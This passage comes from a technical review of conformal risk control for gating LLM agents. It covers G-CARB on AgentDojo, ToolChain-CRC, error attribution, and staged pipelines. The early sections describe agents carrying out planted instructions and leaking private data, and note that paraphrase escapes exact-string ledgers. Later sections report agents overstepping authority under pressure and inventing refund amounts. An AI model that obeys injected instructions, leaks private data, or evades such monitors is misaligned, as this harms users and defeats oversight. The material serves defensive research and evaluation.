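Giving the scorer the full history would supply the missing context, but long histories contain private material unrelated to the current action. Yu and colleagues therefore propose G-CARB, which selects the relevant records by following the data. It links an earlier record to a later action if they share an identifier, if the later action declares the earlier output as its input, or if exact content reappears. When a proposed outgoing action connects back to a private source, the scorer receives the chain between them, which here is the certificate, the note and the email. Otherwise, it receives the proposed action and the records that feed into it. The ledger still covers everything the agent has executed.

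The scorer adds up fixed weights and doesn't call a language model. An external send has a base risk score of 0.37, which rises to 0.99 if a chain links it to a private source. If the agent has read something private but unrelated to the message, the send scores 0.63 with the full history and 0.37 after G-CARB removes that read.

### Results on AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues tested the gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does a harmless task using tools whose output may contain planted instructions. They recorded 984 runs without a gate for each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The ledger registered an event when the agent carried out a planted instruction, or when a marker string from private data reached an outgoing or financial action. Such events occurred in 130 of the Qwen2.5 runs and 221 of the Qwen3 runs. They then split each model's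 runs in half at random 200 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

One gate calibrated the rate of harmful steps, and the others calibrated the run's ledger loss. The table gives mean results in percent. Its last three columns are for a run-level gate whose scorer received the proposed action and the same number of earlier records as G-CARB would have chosen, but selected at random.

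| Model and budget | Step-level gate: harmful steps | Step-level gate: harmful runs | Run-level gate: harmful runs | Run-level gate: runs stopped | Run-level gate: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 2.7 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 51.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 2.7 | 13.3 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3, 5% | 3.4 | 15.4 | 4.1 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, 10% | 4.4 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 53.5 | 10.7 |

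Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5% of Qwen3 runs did harm. In three of the four settings, the step-level gate met its own budget but left these rates unchanged. Dividing 13.3 by 2.7 suggests that the harmful runs had only about five actions each, so even slight dilution by harmless actions was enough to keep the step-level rate within budget. The step-level gate scored each proposed action without its history, so the table does not isolate the effect of calibrating by step rather than by run. But a gate already within its budget does not need to block any actions, whatever information its scorer uses.

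Run-level calibration kept the average harm within the budget, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% under the 5% budget. With Qwen3 and the same budget, the gate stopped nearly every run. G-CARB's median threshold there was 0.25, and any external send scores 0.37, so in a typical split no external send could pass. The threshold also varied with the split, ranging from 0.44 to 0.72 for Qwen2.5 at 5%. Because the guarantee is an average, harm in a single test half can exceed the budget.

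G-CARB's selection caused fewer unnecessary stops than the full history did. For Qwen2.5 at the 5% budget, the share of runs stopped fell by 16 percentage points and the share of tasks completed rose by 10. For Qwen3 at the 10% budget, the changes were 29 and 8 points. But randomly selected records did almost as well. Yu and colleagues repeated the random selection with 20 seeds at the 5% budget, and the share of runs stopped never differed from G-CARB's by more than 0.3 points.

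On this benchmark, the gain came from shortening the history, not from keeping the right records. This is unsurprising because private or planted text in view adds to the score whether or not it bears on the proposed action, so removing almost any records lowers the score. Many AgentDojo events also involve no chain of private data, since carrying out a planted instruction to transfer money is enough to count as one. A learned scorer that could ignore irrelevant records might gain less from cutting them, but nobody has tested that here.

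### Constructed leaks

To find out when the choice of records does matter, Yu and colleagues built two sets of artificial runs. The first contains 80 leaks and 240 harmless runs that resemble them. In the harmless runs, the agent sends only public data, reads private data but sends nothing, or reads private data and then sends an unrelated public document. The second set has 2,000 runs of 20 actions each, which alternate between a private task and a public one. About 39% of its test runs were harmful.

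With a 10% run budget, every run-level gate prevented all the leaks in both sets. They differed in what else they stopped:

| Records given to the scorer | Harmless runs stopped, first set | All runs stopped, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action only | 67% | 39% |
| Recent records only | 33% | 100% |
| Random records, same number as G-CARB | 67% | 90.5% |
| Full history | 33% | 100% |
| G-CARB's chain | 0% | 39% |

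A gate that saw only the proposed action was enough in the second set, where it stopped 39% of runs, all of them harmful. It failed badly in the first set, because a leak and a public email look alike without the history. A gate that saw the full history stopped harmless updates in the second set because of the neighboring private task. G-CARB avoided both errors. However, these runs contain exactly the kind of chain that G-CARB follows, marked with clean identifiers, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would help a real agent.

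### Harm in longer runs

If harm can build up over steps, longer runs should produce more of it. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* with 180 scenarios and five models. In each scenario, a second language model plays someone who pushes the agent to overstep its authority, adapting its messages to what the agent has done so far. Raising the limit from 4 turns to 10 increased the number of unsafe runs from 78 of 180 (43.3%) to 89 (49.4%), with a p-value of 0.035 in a paired test.

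Much of the rise came from scenarios about errors that accumulate over many steps, where unsafe runs rose from 22 to 28 out of 35. In scenarios about an agent gradually abandoning its original goal, the count was 22 of 35 under both limits. Unsafe runs in the other 110 scenarios rose from 34 to 39.

The overall rise is far smaller than independent risks would produce. If every turn carried the same risk, 43.3% over four turns would become about 76% over ten. Part of the gap arises because some runs ended before the limit. Scenarios also differ, and an agent that resists the pressure for four turns may well resist it for six more. In a separate analysis, Jia and colleagues found that the first unsafe act came within two turns in 93 of 170 unsafe runs. The extra turns also gave the second model more chances to apply pressure, so the experiment can't separate harm caused by combining harmless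 actions from harm caused by repeated pressure.

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) describe another way earlier steps matter: an approval can expire, or the recipient can change, before the agent acts on it. They therefore judge each action by the permissions in force when the agent takes it. Their runs averaged 14.7 turns, and the unsafe completion rates of 13 models ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Because the rates differ so much, a threshold calibrated on one model's runs can't be assumed to work for another model.

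### Harm outside the ledger

The guarantee covers only events that somebody declared in advance. Paying the plumber's invoice twice counts as harm if the ledger has an entry for duplicate payments, and otherwise the loss is 0. Zhou and colleagues needed 150 such rules for their tasks, on topics from allergies to expired consent, and a real assistant would meet cases that none of those rules covers.

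The alternative is to have someone read each calibration run in full and decide whether it did harm. This can catch unexpected harms, but it makes the labels noisier. When Jia and colleagues had pairs of people label 160 runs as safe or unsafe, the pairs agreed on 80% of them. Individual labels matched the language model judge's 78% of the time. Yu and colleagues have not checked their ledger against human labels, so its error rate is unknown.

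Even a declared leak can go unrecorded if the agent rewrites the data. The AgentDojo ledger checks for an exact marker string, which a paraphrased summary does not contain. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with labelling data by origin, because language models paraphrase and combine their inputs and the labels get lost. Treating everything derived from a private source as private would be safer but could block much of the agent's useful work.

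Yu and colleagues removed the identifiers that link records, the exact text, or both from their constructed leaks, and kept the threshold fixed. The gate found every leak when either kind of trace remained, but none when both were gone, and harm then returned to the unguarded level of 50%. The researchers could measure this harm because they had built the runs and knew which ones were leaks. A ledger that relies on the same exact text would also have missed the leaks and recorded a loss of zero. Calibrating on more runs would not fix this, because the error is in the labels.

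Better tracing can at least improve the labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that examines finished runs for similar meaning as well as matching text, and records where stored data came from so that a later session can recover its origin. The method also tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without the suspect input. On the team's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.928 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.522 for a method based on labels and known tool paths. The analysis comes too late for a gate that must decide before the email goes out, but it could supply the ledger's entries for calibration, which also takes place after the run.

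The ledger also still counts harm that the agent later repairs. Suppose an agent transfers money to the wrong account and then reverses the transfer, and the gate scores these actions 0.3 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.2, the gate blocks the transfer. At 0.5, it allows the transfer but blocks the reversal. At 0.7, it allows both, and the money comes back. If the loss credited the reversal, it would go from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the threshold rises, but the ordinary conformal argument requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises.

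Angelopoulos shows that the argument needs this condition only to keep the chosen threshold stable when one case is removed, so a loss that gives credit for repair would need another proof of stability. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead gives guarantees for any bounded loss, with an explicit limit on how far the risk can exceed the target. One could also assign each threshold the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, as Yu and colleagues do for the step rate. In the transfer example, this changes 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, which restores the guarantee but removes the credit for the repair. The question doesn't arise for a leaked certificate, because a sent email can't be taken back and there is no repair to credit.

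## A search-and-tools agent calibrated on complete runs

Many agents only search a collection of documents, call a calculator or a database, and write an answer. The user sees only the answer, which can look fine even when the agent found the wrong document or relied on a faulty tool. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore calibrates a gate on the complete run rather than on the answer alone.

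### What a check on the answer leaves out

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 questions about a company's travel rules, and a gate that scores only the final answers releases 800 of them. An auditor then goes through the released runs:

| Released runs | Number | Failures, judged by the answer | Failures, judged by the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visibly wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Answer looks right, but the search or a tool failed | 90 | 0 | 90 |
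| Nothing failed | 670 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all 1,000 questions | | 4% | 13% |

With a limit of 5%, the gate passes if only the answers count and fails if the whole run counts. Let A be 1 if the gate releases the answer, V be 1 if the answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if V or U is 1, so

E[A × run failure] = E[A × V] + E[A × (1 − V) × U]

Calibrating on the answer limits E[A × V], which is 4% here, but it limits the other term, which is 9% here, only if the answer's score happens to reflect upstream failures.

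Some of the 90 will be wrong answers that looked right. Others will be right by luck, perhaps because the agent read last year's rules and nothing had changed. Whether a lucky run counts as a failure depends on what the audit is for. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that had to cancel a customer's duplicate bookings. It cancelled the right ones and got full marks on the benchmark, but it never looked the bookings up again to confirm. This could matter if a cancellation fails silently. The same audit also flagged the agent for commenting that the new itinerary made more sense, which hardly matters.

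Such violations are common. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on customer service tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes violated at least one of six requirements, such as following company policy and reporting data correctly. On the retail tasks, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when runs had to meet all six requirements to count. The researchers read all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks and confirmed a violation in about 95% of them. Not all of these violations are upstream failures, because some, such as an invented refund amount, appear in the message the customer reads.

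### From step scores to a run score

In ToolChain-CRC, each step gets a score between 0 and 1 while the agent is working. Afterwards, a person, a reference answer or an automatic check labels whether the step really failed. The run score combines the step scores:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

The run label combines the step labels in the same way, so if the labels are 0 or 1, a run fails if any step fails. The gate releases the answer if the run score is at or below the threshold λ. The *accepted-run loss* is the run label if the gate releases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The conformal formula sets λ from past runs. If complete runs are exchangeable, the theorem guarantees that the expected accepted-run loss on a new run is at most α.

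The theorem does not require the step scores to be true probabilities or the steps to be independent. If both conditions held, the run score would be the probability of at least one failure. A bad search may lead to a bad tool call and then to a bad answer, and the three failures count as one failed run.

Here are two runs whose step scores have the same sum:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a source | 0.02 | 0.10 |
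| Search | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Read the passage | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Calculate | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Write the answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Largest step score | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| **Run score** | **0.47** | **0.41** |
| Sum of step scores | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The run score always lies between the largest step score and the sum of the step scores. In run A it is barely above the largest, so nearly all the risk comes from the search. In run B it is four times the largest, so no single step accounts for most of the risk. If the agent in run A searched again and the new search scored 0.02, the run score would fall to 0.10. Improving one step of run B in the same way would lower its run score only to 0.36.

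However, the theorem does not cover such a repair. The loss is 0 whenever the gate intervenes, and Opoku and Banahene include a new search or a safer tool as possible interventions. If the agent still gives a wrong answer afterwards, the loss does not count that error. CORA's second model created the same gap when it released actions that the gate had rejected. The limit holds if the intervention ends the agent's part in the task, because the agent abstains or hands over to a person.

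Another step can never lower the run score. The gate can therefore stop a run as soon as the score passes λ and still release the same answers as if it had waited until the end. But long runs score high even when nothing is wrong. Fifty steps at 0.02 each give a run score of 0.64, so the gate could reject that run and accept run A, which has a doubtful search.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the steps' confidences, which removes the effect of length. The fifty-step run would score 0.02. Replacing one of its steps with a search at 0.42 would raise the score only to 0.03, so one serious problem barely changes the score of a long run. *TRACER* (2026) builds its run score from the worst steps. This avoids both the effect of length and the dilution of serious problems, but it ignores small doubts even when there are many.

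How the scores from each step are combined can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) measured how often a confidence score ranks a successful run above a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. For one model on telecom support tasks, a token-probability score averaged over all steps reached 0.725, while the same score from the first step alone reached 0.228, far worse than guessing. These figures are imprecise because the smaller of the two outcome groups had only 23 runs. Still, no way of combining the steps worked for every model and task.

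Still, improving the step score can help more than improving how steps are combined. In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) sampled alternative lines of reasoning at each step of coding agents' runs and scored how much they branched. This score reached 0.755 when averaged over all steps, against 0.661 for the first step alone. The best of ten older step scores reached 0.584 when averaged the same way.

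### When new runs differ from the old ones

Document collections, tools and users' questions change, so ToolChain-CRC gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. It turns each run into a list of numbers describing the request, the retrieved evidence, the tool calls and the answer. A past run's weight falls exponentially with its distance from the current run or group of runs.

Weighting leaves fewer runs to rely on. The *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted runs would provide the same support:

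n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 100 of 500 past runs used many tools, as current runs do, and each of those 100 gets 20 times the weight of any of the other 400. The effective sample size is then 2,400² / 40,400, or about 143.

Opoku and Banahene's drift theorem requires the weighted loss on past runs to be at least √(log(m/δ) / (2 n_eff)) below α, where m is the number of candidate thresholds and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The risk on current runs is then at most α + L × W, where W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted past runs, and L is the most the failure rate can change per unit of distance.

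The margin is often too large to be useful. With 143 effective runs, 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points. If the limit is 8%, a threshold would need a negative weighted loss to qualify, so none does. It takes nearly 600 effective runs just to reduce the margin to 8 points.

L and W also have to be estimated. Opoku and Banahene compare groups of 60 past runs and set L at the 90th percentile of the observed slopes, so one pair of groups in ten had a steeper slope. For W they use the distance between average runs, which can underestimate W but never overestimate it. If half of the past runs were very short and half very long, and all current runs are of medium length, the averages match although the runs differ. More fundamentally, the data can't guarantee that similar-looking runs fail at similar rates. If a database starts returning outdated prices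 in the usual format, the runs look the same but fail much more often.

Earlier papers also used similarity weights. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses them to adapt a threshold to the case at hand. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proves a limit with an added drift term for weights fixed in advance, but tests similarity weights only in experiments. The drift term is unnecessary if the weights are the true ratios of new to old frequencies and nothing else has changed. According to *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), it is still an open question whether the guarantee holds when those ratios are estimated.

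### An alarm before the answer

ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm for use during a run, which works like the sceptic's stake in the household bills example. After each step, it multiplies a running score by exp(η(R − α) − ψ), where R is the step's risk, η sets the size of the bet and ψ is a correction. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/δ, and Ville's inequality keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below δ. The proof requires that η and ψ are fixed before each step, and that the bet does not gain on average while the risk is acceptable.

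For risks between 0 and 1, ψ = η²/8 is always large enough. With η = 2 and α = 8%, a failed step multiplies the score by 3.8 and a clean step multiplies it by 0.52. Three failures in a row would raise the score above 20, the alarm level for δ = 5%.

The audited labels usually arrive after the run, so a live alarm has to use the raw step scores for R. A false alarm then means an alarm on a run with acceptable scores, whether or not its steps actually failed. The alarm may also compare each step with a limit meant for the whole run. If five independent steps each have an 8% risk of failure, the run has a 34% risk, yet each step counts as acceptable. Opoku and Banahene report no results for the alarm, so its rates of false alarms and missed detections in practice are unknown.

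### Scripted tests and a live one

The experiments all calibrate on one set of conditions and then make the task harder. In the tool-chain simulation, the search, the tool and the final answer can each fail, and all three become less reliable. The search-and-tools simulation does the same with general, technical and mathematical questions. Two other tests use SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and make the task harder by adding more distracting passages. One records whether the retrieved passage supports the answer. The other is a scripted pipeline that retrieves, answers and verifies, designed so that unsupported answers can still look confident.

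The "live" benchmark runs a loop that routes a question, searches SQuAD passages, sometimes calls a counting tool, and checks the result. It doesn't use a language model, so it is live only in that the searches and tool calls really take place.

The limit was 8% throughout. The table gives failed runs released after the change as a percentage of all runs, with the percentage of runs stopped in brackets. For the two simulations, the percentage stopped also includes runs from before the change.

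| Test | Answer only | Complete run | Complete run with drift weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-chain simulation | 10.4 (57) | 1.3 (64) | 0.6 (68) |
| Search-and-tools simulation | 10.4 (75) | 0.4 (81) | 0.3 (85) |
| SQuAD retrieval | 31.7 (45) | 0.0 (68) | 0.0 (69) |
| Scripted SQuAD pipeline | 12.2 (59) | 1.0 (55) | 1.0 (58) |
| Live benchmark | 35.5 (56) | 22.9 (not reported) | 5.5 (86) |

A lower failure rate may only reflect stopping more runs. The scripted pipeline is the most convincing of the first four tests because calibrating on complete runs reduced failures by more than 90% while stopping slightly fewer runs. But these tests were built so that the answer's score would miss upstream failures, so they show how much damage missing those failures can do without measuring how large the problem is in real agents.

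Repeating the two simulations with 20 random seeds gave similar results. The rate of released failures averaged 11.0% and 10.2% with answer-only calibration, and 1.9% and 0.5% with the full method. Changing the set-up had a larger effect than changing the seed. In a separate sweep over different limits, the rate for answer-only calibration in the search-and-tools simulation was 20.6% at the same 8% limit, twice the figure in the table.

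In the live benchmark, the gate calibrated on complete runs without drift weights released almost three times as many failures as the limit allowed, and did worse than a gate based on the request and retrieval alone (14.5%). The full method met the limit, but the drift theorem can't explain this result. With a mean effective sample size of 321, the required margin would exceed 8 points, even with just four candidate thresholds and 95% confidence.

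The full method released answers for 13.6% of the live tasks. Failed runs accounted for 5.5 of those percentage points, or about 40% of the answers users received. This is within the 8% limit because the limit, as with CORA, applies to released failures as a share of all runs.

However, the test was extremely hard. The search failed in 91.4% of tasks, so at most 8.6% had no failure. The full method released good runs in 8.1% of all tasks, which was nearly all the good runs available. Answer-only calibration released the same 8.1%, along with more than six times as many failures.

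Any gate would also have had to stop most runs. With at least 91.4% of runs failing, a gate must stop at least 83.4% of all runs to keep released failures within 8% of all runs. That minimum rises to 90.7% if the 8% limit applies to released answers only. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a gate must then stop at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, where μ is the failure rate without a gate and α is the limit. An operator can work out this minimum from a sample of audited runs before building a gate.

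### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

After a run fails, its step scores can help locate the error, but they don't give the probability that a suspected step caused the failure. The method in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) returns a sequence of consecutive steps that contains the *decisive error* with a chosen probability, such as 80%. *CORRECT* (2025) defines this error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

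One version of the method keeps the beginning of the run. A scorer rates how likely each step is to be the decisive error. The method adds up these ratings from the first step onward, divides by the length of the run, and keeps the longest beginning whose result stays within a threshold. The threshold is based on past failed runs whose decisive error has been marked, and is high enough to keep that error in slightly more than 80% of them. The guarantee holds if the runs are exchangeable. Other versions keep the end of the run or a stretch in the middle.

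If every step had the same rating, this method would keep the same fraction of every run, and the results suggest that it often comes close to doing so. On mathematics problems with artificially inserted early errors, the version that keeps the beginning ruled out 64% of steps with a scorer no better than guessing, and 65% with a trained scorer that picked the right step 73% of the time. The stretch it returns thus seems to depend mainly on where errors usually occur, and much less on the particular run. A method that could return scattered steps ruled out 21% with the first scorer and 78% with the trained one.

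On Who&When, a set of 184 real failed runs with human labels, the best version that returned a continuous stretch of steps ruled out only 31% of the steps in a run at the 80% level. *DCFA* (2026) calls this data set the only widely adopted benchmark for the task, so there is little other evidence from real runs.

A continuous stretch is useful in practice because the agent can return to the stretch's first step and try again. Feng, Sui and colleagues tested this on three sets of 100 failed runs, using the version that keeps the end. The agent then solved 77%, 68% and 75% of the tasks, compared with 76%, 67% and 71% when it restarted from the single most suspicious step. These differences are within the margin of error. On the runs with early errors, the agent redid 90% of its steps, so starting over might have worked as well, but they did not test that.

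The method also assumes that each failed run has one decisive error. A run like B, with several weak steps, may not have one. If the search returned the wrong document and the calculation was also wrong, correcting either alone might still leave a wrong answer. In that case, no single step meets the definition of a decisive error, so the guarantee does not apply.

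## A staged security pipeline and the division of one error budget

ToolChain-CRC needs scores for every step from the same past runs. A company often can't get these, because it assembles its agent from parts that different teams or vendors built and tested separately. Each part comes with its own error limit, and the company has to work out what those limits mean for the whole run. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) does this for an agent that examines network traffic in two stages.

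### A category, then a variant

A language model reads the record of one network connection and assigns it to one of five categories: normal traffic, denial of service (overloading a server until it stops responding), probing for weaknesses, attacks on credentials, or exploitation of a flaw. A further stage identifies the variant of the attack. For denial of service, it chooses among four variants, each named after an attack tool such as Slowloris. If the category stage mistakes an attack for normal traffic, the variant stage cannot identify it.

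Each stage returns a *prediction set*, which contains every label to which the model assigns at least a minimum probability. The stage fails if the true label is not in the set. Conformal calibration chooses the minimum with the formula used for the household bills, with a loss of 1 for each past case whose true label fell outside the set. If the category set contains several categories, the agent runs the variant stage for each. The run fails if either stage fails.

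Li set an error budget of 10% for the whole run and gave each stage 5%. Across six open models and two public datasets, the sets from both stages contained the true label in 92.7% of runs on average, within the budget. One of the twelve model-dataset combinations fell slightly short, at 89.4%. That can happen by chance, since the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

Few of the failures were wrong labels. Nearly every set contained one label or none. At the category stage, about 3.6% of sets were empty, while only about 0.5% of connections got a wrong category. The empty sets result from the calibration, which allows 5% misses and so uses a minimum probability that about 5% of true labels don't reach, even if the model's top choice is almost always right. An agent that passes empty sets to a human analyst would therefore mislabel far fewer than 7.3% of attacks.

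The test was also narrower than the real job, because it included only denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and probes from the other. The 92.7% does not cover normal traffic, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Sum, product and worst score

The simplest way to combine stage limits is to add them, which the union bound allows however the stages depend on each other. To keep a run of K stages within an error budget α, one can give each stage a limit of α/K, known as the Bonferroni correction. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divided a robot's failure budget evenly over its time steps.

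Multiplying gives a slightly tighter bound but needs a stronger guarantee from each stage. Suppose the variant stage fails in at most 5% of the runs *in which the category stage succeeded*. Both stages then succeed with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the run risk is at most 9.75% instead of 10%. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require independence.

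Ordinary calibration does not provide the stronger guarantee. If the variant stage fails on 5% of all connections, all of them among the 95% that the category stage got right, its conditional failure rate is 5.26% and the run risk is back at 10%. One could fix the category threshold and then calibrate the variant stage only on past cases that passed that threshold. Li does not check whether the condition holds in the experiments.

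The remaining method, joint calibration, uses a single threshold for all stages. Each stage gets a score, for instance one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. All the scores are below a threshold exactly when the highest is, so a past run can enter the conformal formula as one number, its highest stage score. As with any calibration on whole runs, the stages may depend on each other in any way.

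The methods differ enormously in how much data they need. For a run budget of 5% over 50 steps, the minimum is:

| Method | Limit for each step | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, split evenly | 0.1% | 999 at each step |
| Product, split evenly | 0.1025% | 975 at each step, all from runs with no earlier failure |
| Joint, on the worst score | none | 19 whole runs |

*A level is not a rank* (2026), an audit of software for conformal prediction, gives the general minimum for an even split as K/α − 1 cases. The audit also found that in 7 of 14 settings, the software returned a finite interval even though there were fewer cases than this minimum.

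Each step has its own threshold, so the steps can't share cases as they do in CORA, and the 999 cases have to come from 999 different runs.

Nineteen runs is the minimum, and the threshold is then the highest of the 19 runs' worst scores, so one unusual run determines it. If the runs are independent and no scores tie, the true failure rate exceeds 10% for about one in seven calibration sets. The high-probability guarantee again requires at least 59 runs.

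### Robots that ask for help

Joint calibration reached language-model agents through robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for robots that receive ambiguous instructions. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should ask which one. At each step, a language model writes four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability. The robot keeps the options whose probability is above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

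To calibrate a plan of several steps, Ren and colleagues took the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. The score is one minus the probability, so the lowest probability gives the worst score of the run. The robot doesn't need to know later steps in advance, because it applies the same threshold to each step as it comes.

But a mistake early in a plan leads the robot into situations that the calibration plans do not contain, since those plans assume that every earlier action was correct. The proof avoids this problem because it only has to cover the steps up to the first miss. Until then, the robot has either chosen the correct action itself or got it from the person, so the run looks like a calibration run. After a miss, the situations may change completely, but the run already counts as failed. The proof requires that the person always answers correctly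 and that the number of steps is fixed.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to someone's partly stated preferences. The target was 75% success. Over 50 trials, the plan was right in 76% and the robot completed the task in 74%. The small difference may come from the physical execution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Without help, the plan was right only 41% of the time. The robot met its target largely by asking for help, which it did at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. An uncalibrated method with the same plan success asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

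A shared threshold works best when the scores of different steps are comparable. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) uses the maximum error over a forecast's time steps to avoid the union bound. Forecast errors usually grow over time, so the last step would dominate the maximum, and the intervals for early steps would be needlessly wide. The paper therefore weights each step's error, using weights fitted on separate data.

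### PASC

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the worst-score method to software pipelines. Kotte presents it as the first method to reduce joint coverage over several stages to a single maximum score, but the robot planner's use of its lowest probability is the same reduction. The test pipeline finds names in a sentence, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration sentences, all three stages were within their thresholds in 96.4% of test sentences with joint calibration, 93.4% with an even split of the 10% error budget, and 86.5% when each stage had its own 10% limit.

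These results are weaker evidence than they look. Kotte's theorem puts the average coverage of joint calibration between 90% and 90.1% when scores do not tie, but its coverage here was 96.4%. That made it more cautious than the even split of the error budget, which it was supposed to improve on. The threshold was the same in all five random splits, and coverage was also 96.4% when the target was 95%, which suggests that many sentences had nearly identical scores.

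When the target was 80%, joint calibration reached only 76.6%. Kotte attributes this to the shared threshold, but a shared threshold cannot cause an average shortfall if the data are exchangeable. The test sentences seem to have been harder than the calibration sentences. When Kotte pooled the two sets and split them again at random, the name-finding stage's coverage at a 95% target was 95.0%, compared with 90.6% in the original split.

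More seriously, the scores depend on the model's probability for its top choice, whether or not that choice is correct. A name that the model confidently links to the wrong entry therefore counts as covered. The experiment measures how often the pipeline is confident at every stage. To guarantee that the pipeline is right, the theorem would need scores for the true labels.

### Stages that fail together

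Joint calibration requires every stage's score on the same runs. A vendor may supply only a pass or fail for each case, or scores on its own scale. Li mainly studies what one can still prove about such a pipeline.

With two stages, the run risk equals the sum of the stage risks minus their overlap, which is the share of runs in which both stages fail. If each stage fails in 5% of runs and the failures are independent, the overlap is 0.25% and the run risk is 9.75%. Li measured an average correlation of about 0.30 between the stages' failures. At that correlation, the overlap is 1.67% and the run risk is 8.33%. If the stages always failed together, the run risk would be 5%, half the sum of the stage risks.

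If one stage were a backup for the other, so that the run failed only when both did, the same correlation would instead raise the risk, from 0.25% to 1.67%.

### Three stages and their overlaps

It is tempting to treat three stages the same way and subtract the overlap of every pair. Suppose each stage fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each pair fails together in 50. The stage risks add up to 0.30, and subtracting three overlaps of 0.05 leaves 0.15. But this figure can be too low. The same counts can arise in two ways:

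| Stages that fail | Runs, if failures come in threes | Runs, if failures come in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 150 |
| Exactly one | 150 | 0 |
| **Failed runs** | **200** | **150** |

When all three stages fail in the same run, the sum counts that run three times and subtracting the three pairwise overlaps removes it three times, so the total leaves it out. If the stages only ever fail together, the calculated risk is zero however often they fail.

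A *spanning tree* fixes this by subtracting fewer overlaps. It links pairs of stages so that all the stages are connected without loops, which takes two links for three stages and K − 1 for K stages. Subtracting only the linked overlaps gives 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.20, which is correct for one column of the table and cautious for the other. The bound always holds because each failed run still counts at least once. A run in which j stages fail adds j to the sum, and the subtraction removes at most j − 1, because more links among the failed stages would form a loop.

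The mathematics dates from 1976. Li adds that one may choose the best tree after seeing the data, as long as the confidence limits for all stages and all pairs hold at the same time. With 50 steps, the tree uses only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, but these can be enough. In the extreme case where all 50 steps fail in the same 1% of runs, the tree lowers the bound from 50% to the true failure rate of 1%.

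No method that uses only stage risks and pairwise overlaps can do better than 0.20 in the example, because both columns of the table fit the same figures. Li gives a starker case where three stages each fail half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The run risk can be either 73% or 96%. A larger audit would not narrow the range unless it recorded how often all three stages fail together.

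### How large an audit has to be

To use an overlap in a guarantee, one has to show from a sample that it is as large as assumed. Li bounded the run risk of the intrusion-detection pipeline in two ways. One was to audit complete runs, count those in which either stage failed, and compute an upper confidence limit for the run risk directly. The other was to compute an upper limit for each stage's risk and a lower limit for the overlap, and combine them. The table gives the average limits on the run risk in percent. The audit sizes are for the denial-of-service and the probing data.

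| Method | Audit of 397 and 109 cases | Audit of 3,500 and 1,376 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, no audit | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Complete runs | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| Separate stages, without the overlap | not reported | 10.6 |
| Separate stages, minus the overlap | not reported | 9.9 |

With the small audit, the extra information made the limit worse because sampling uncertainty outweighed the benefit of the overlap. With the large audit, using complete runs lowered the limit by 13.7% relative to the even split, or about 1.4 percentage points, while using separate stages lowered it by 0.6%, or about 0.06 points. These reductions don't reflect one advantage of the audited limits, which is that they apply with high confidence to the particular thresholds in use, while the even split's 10% is an average over possible calibration sets.

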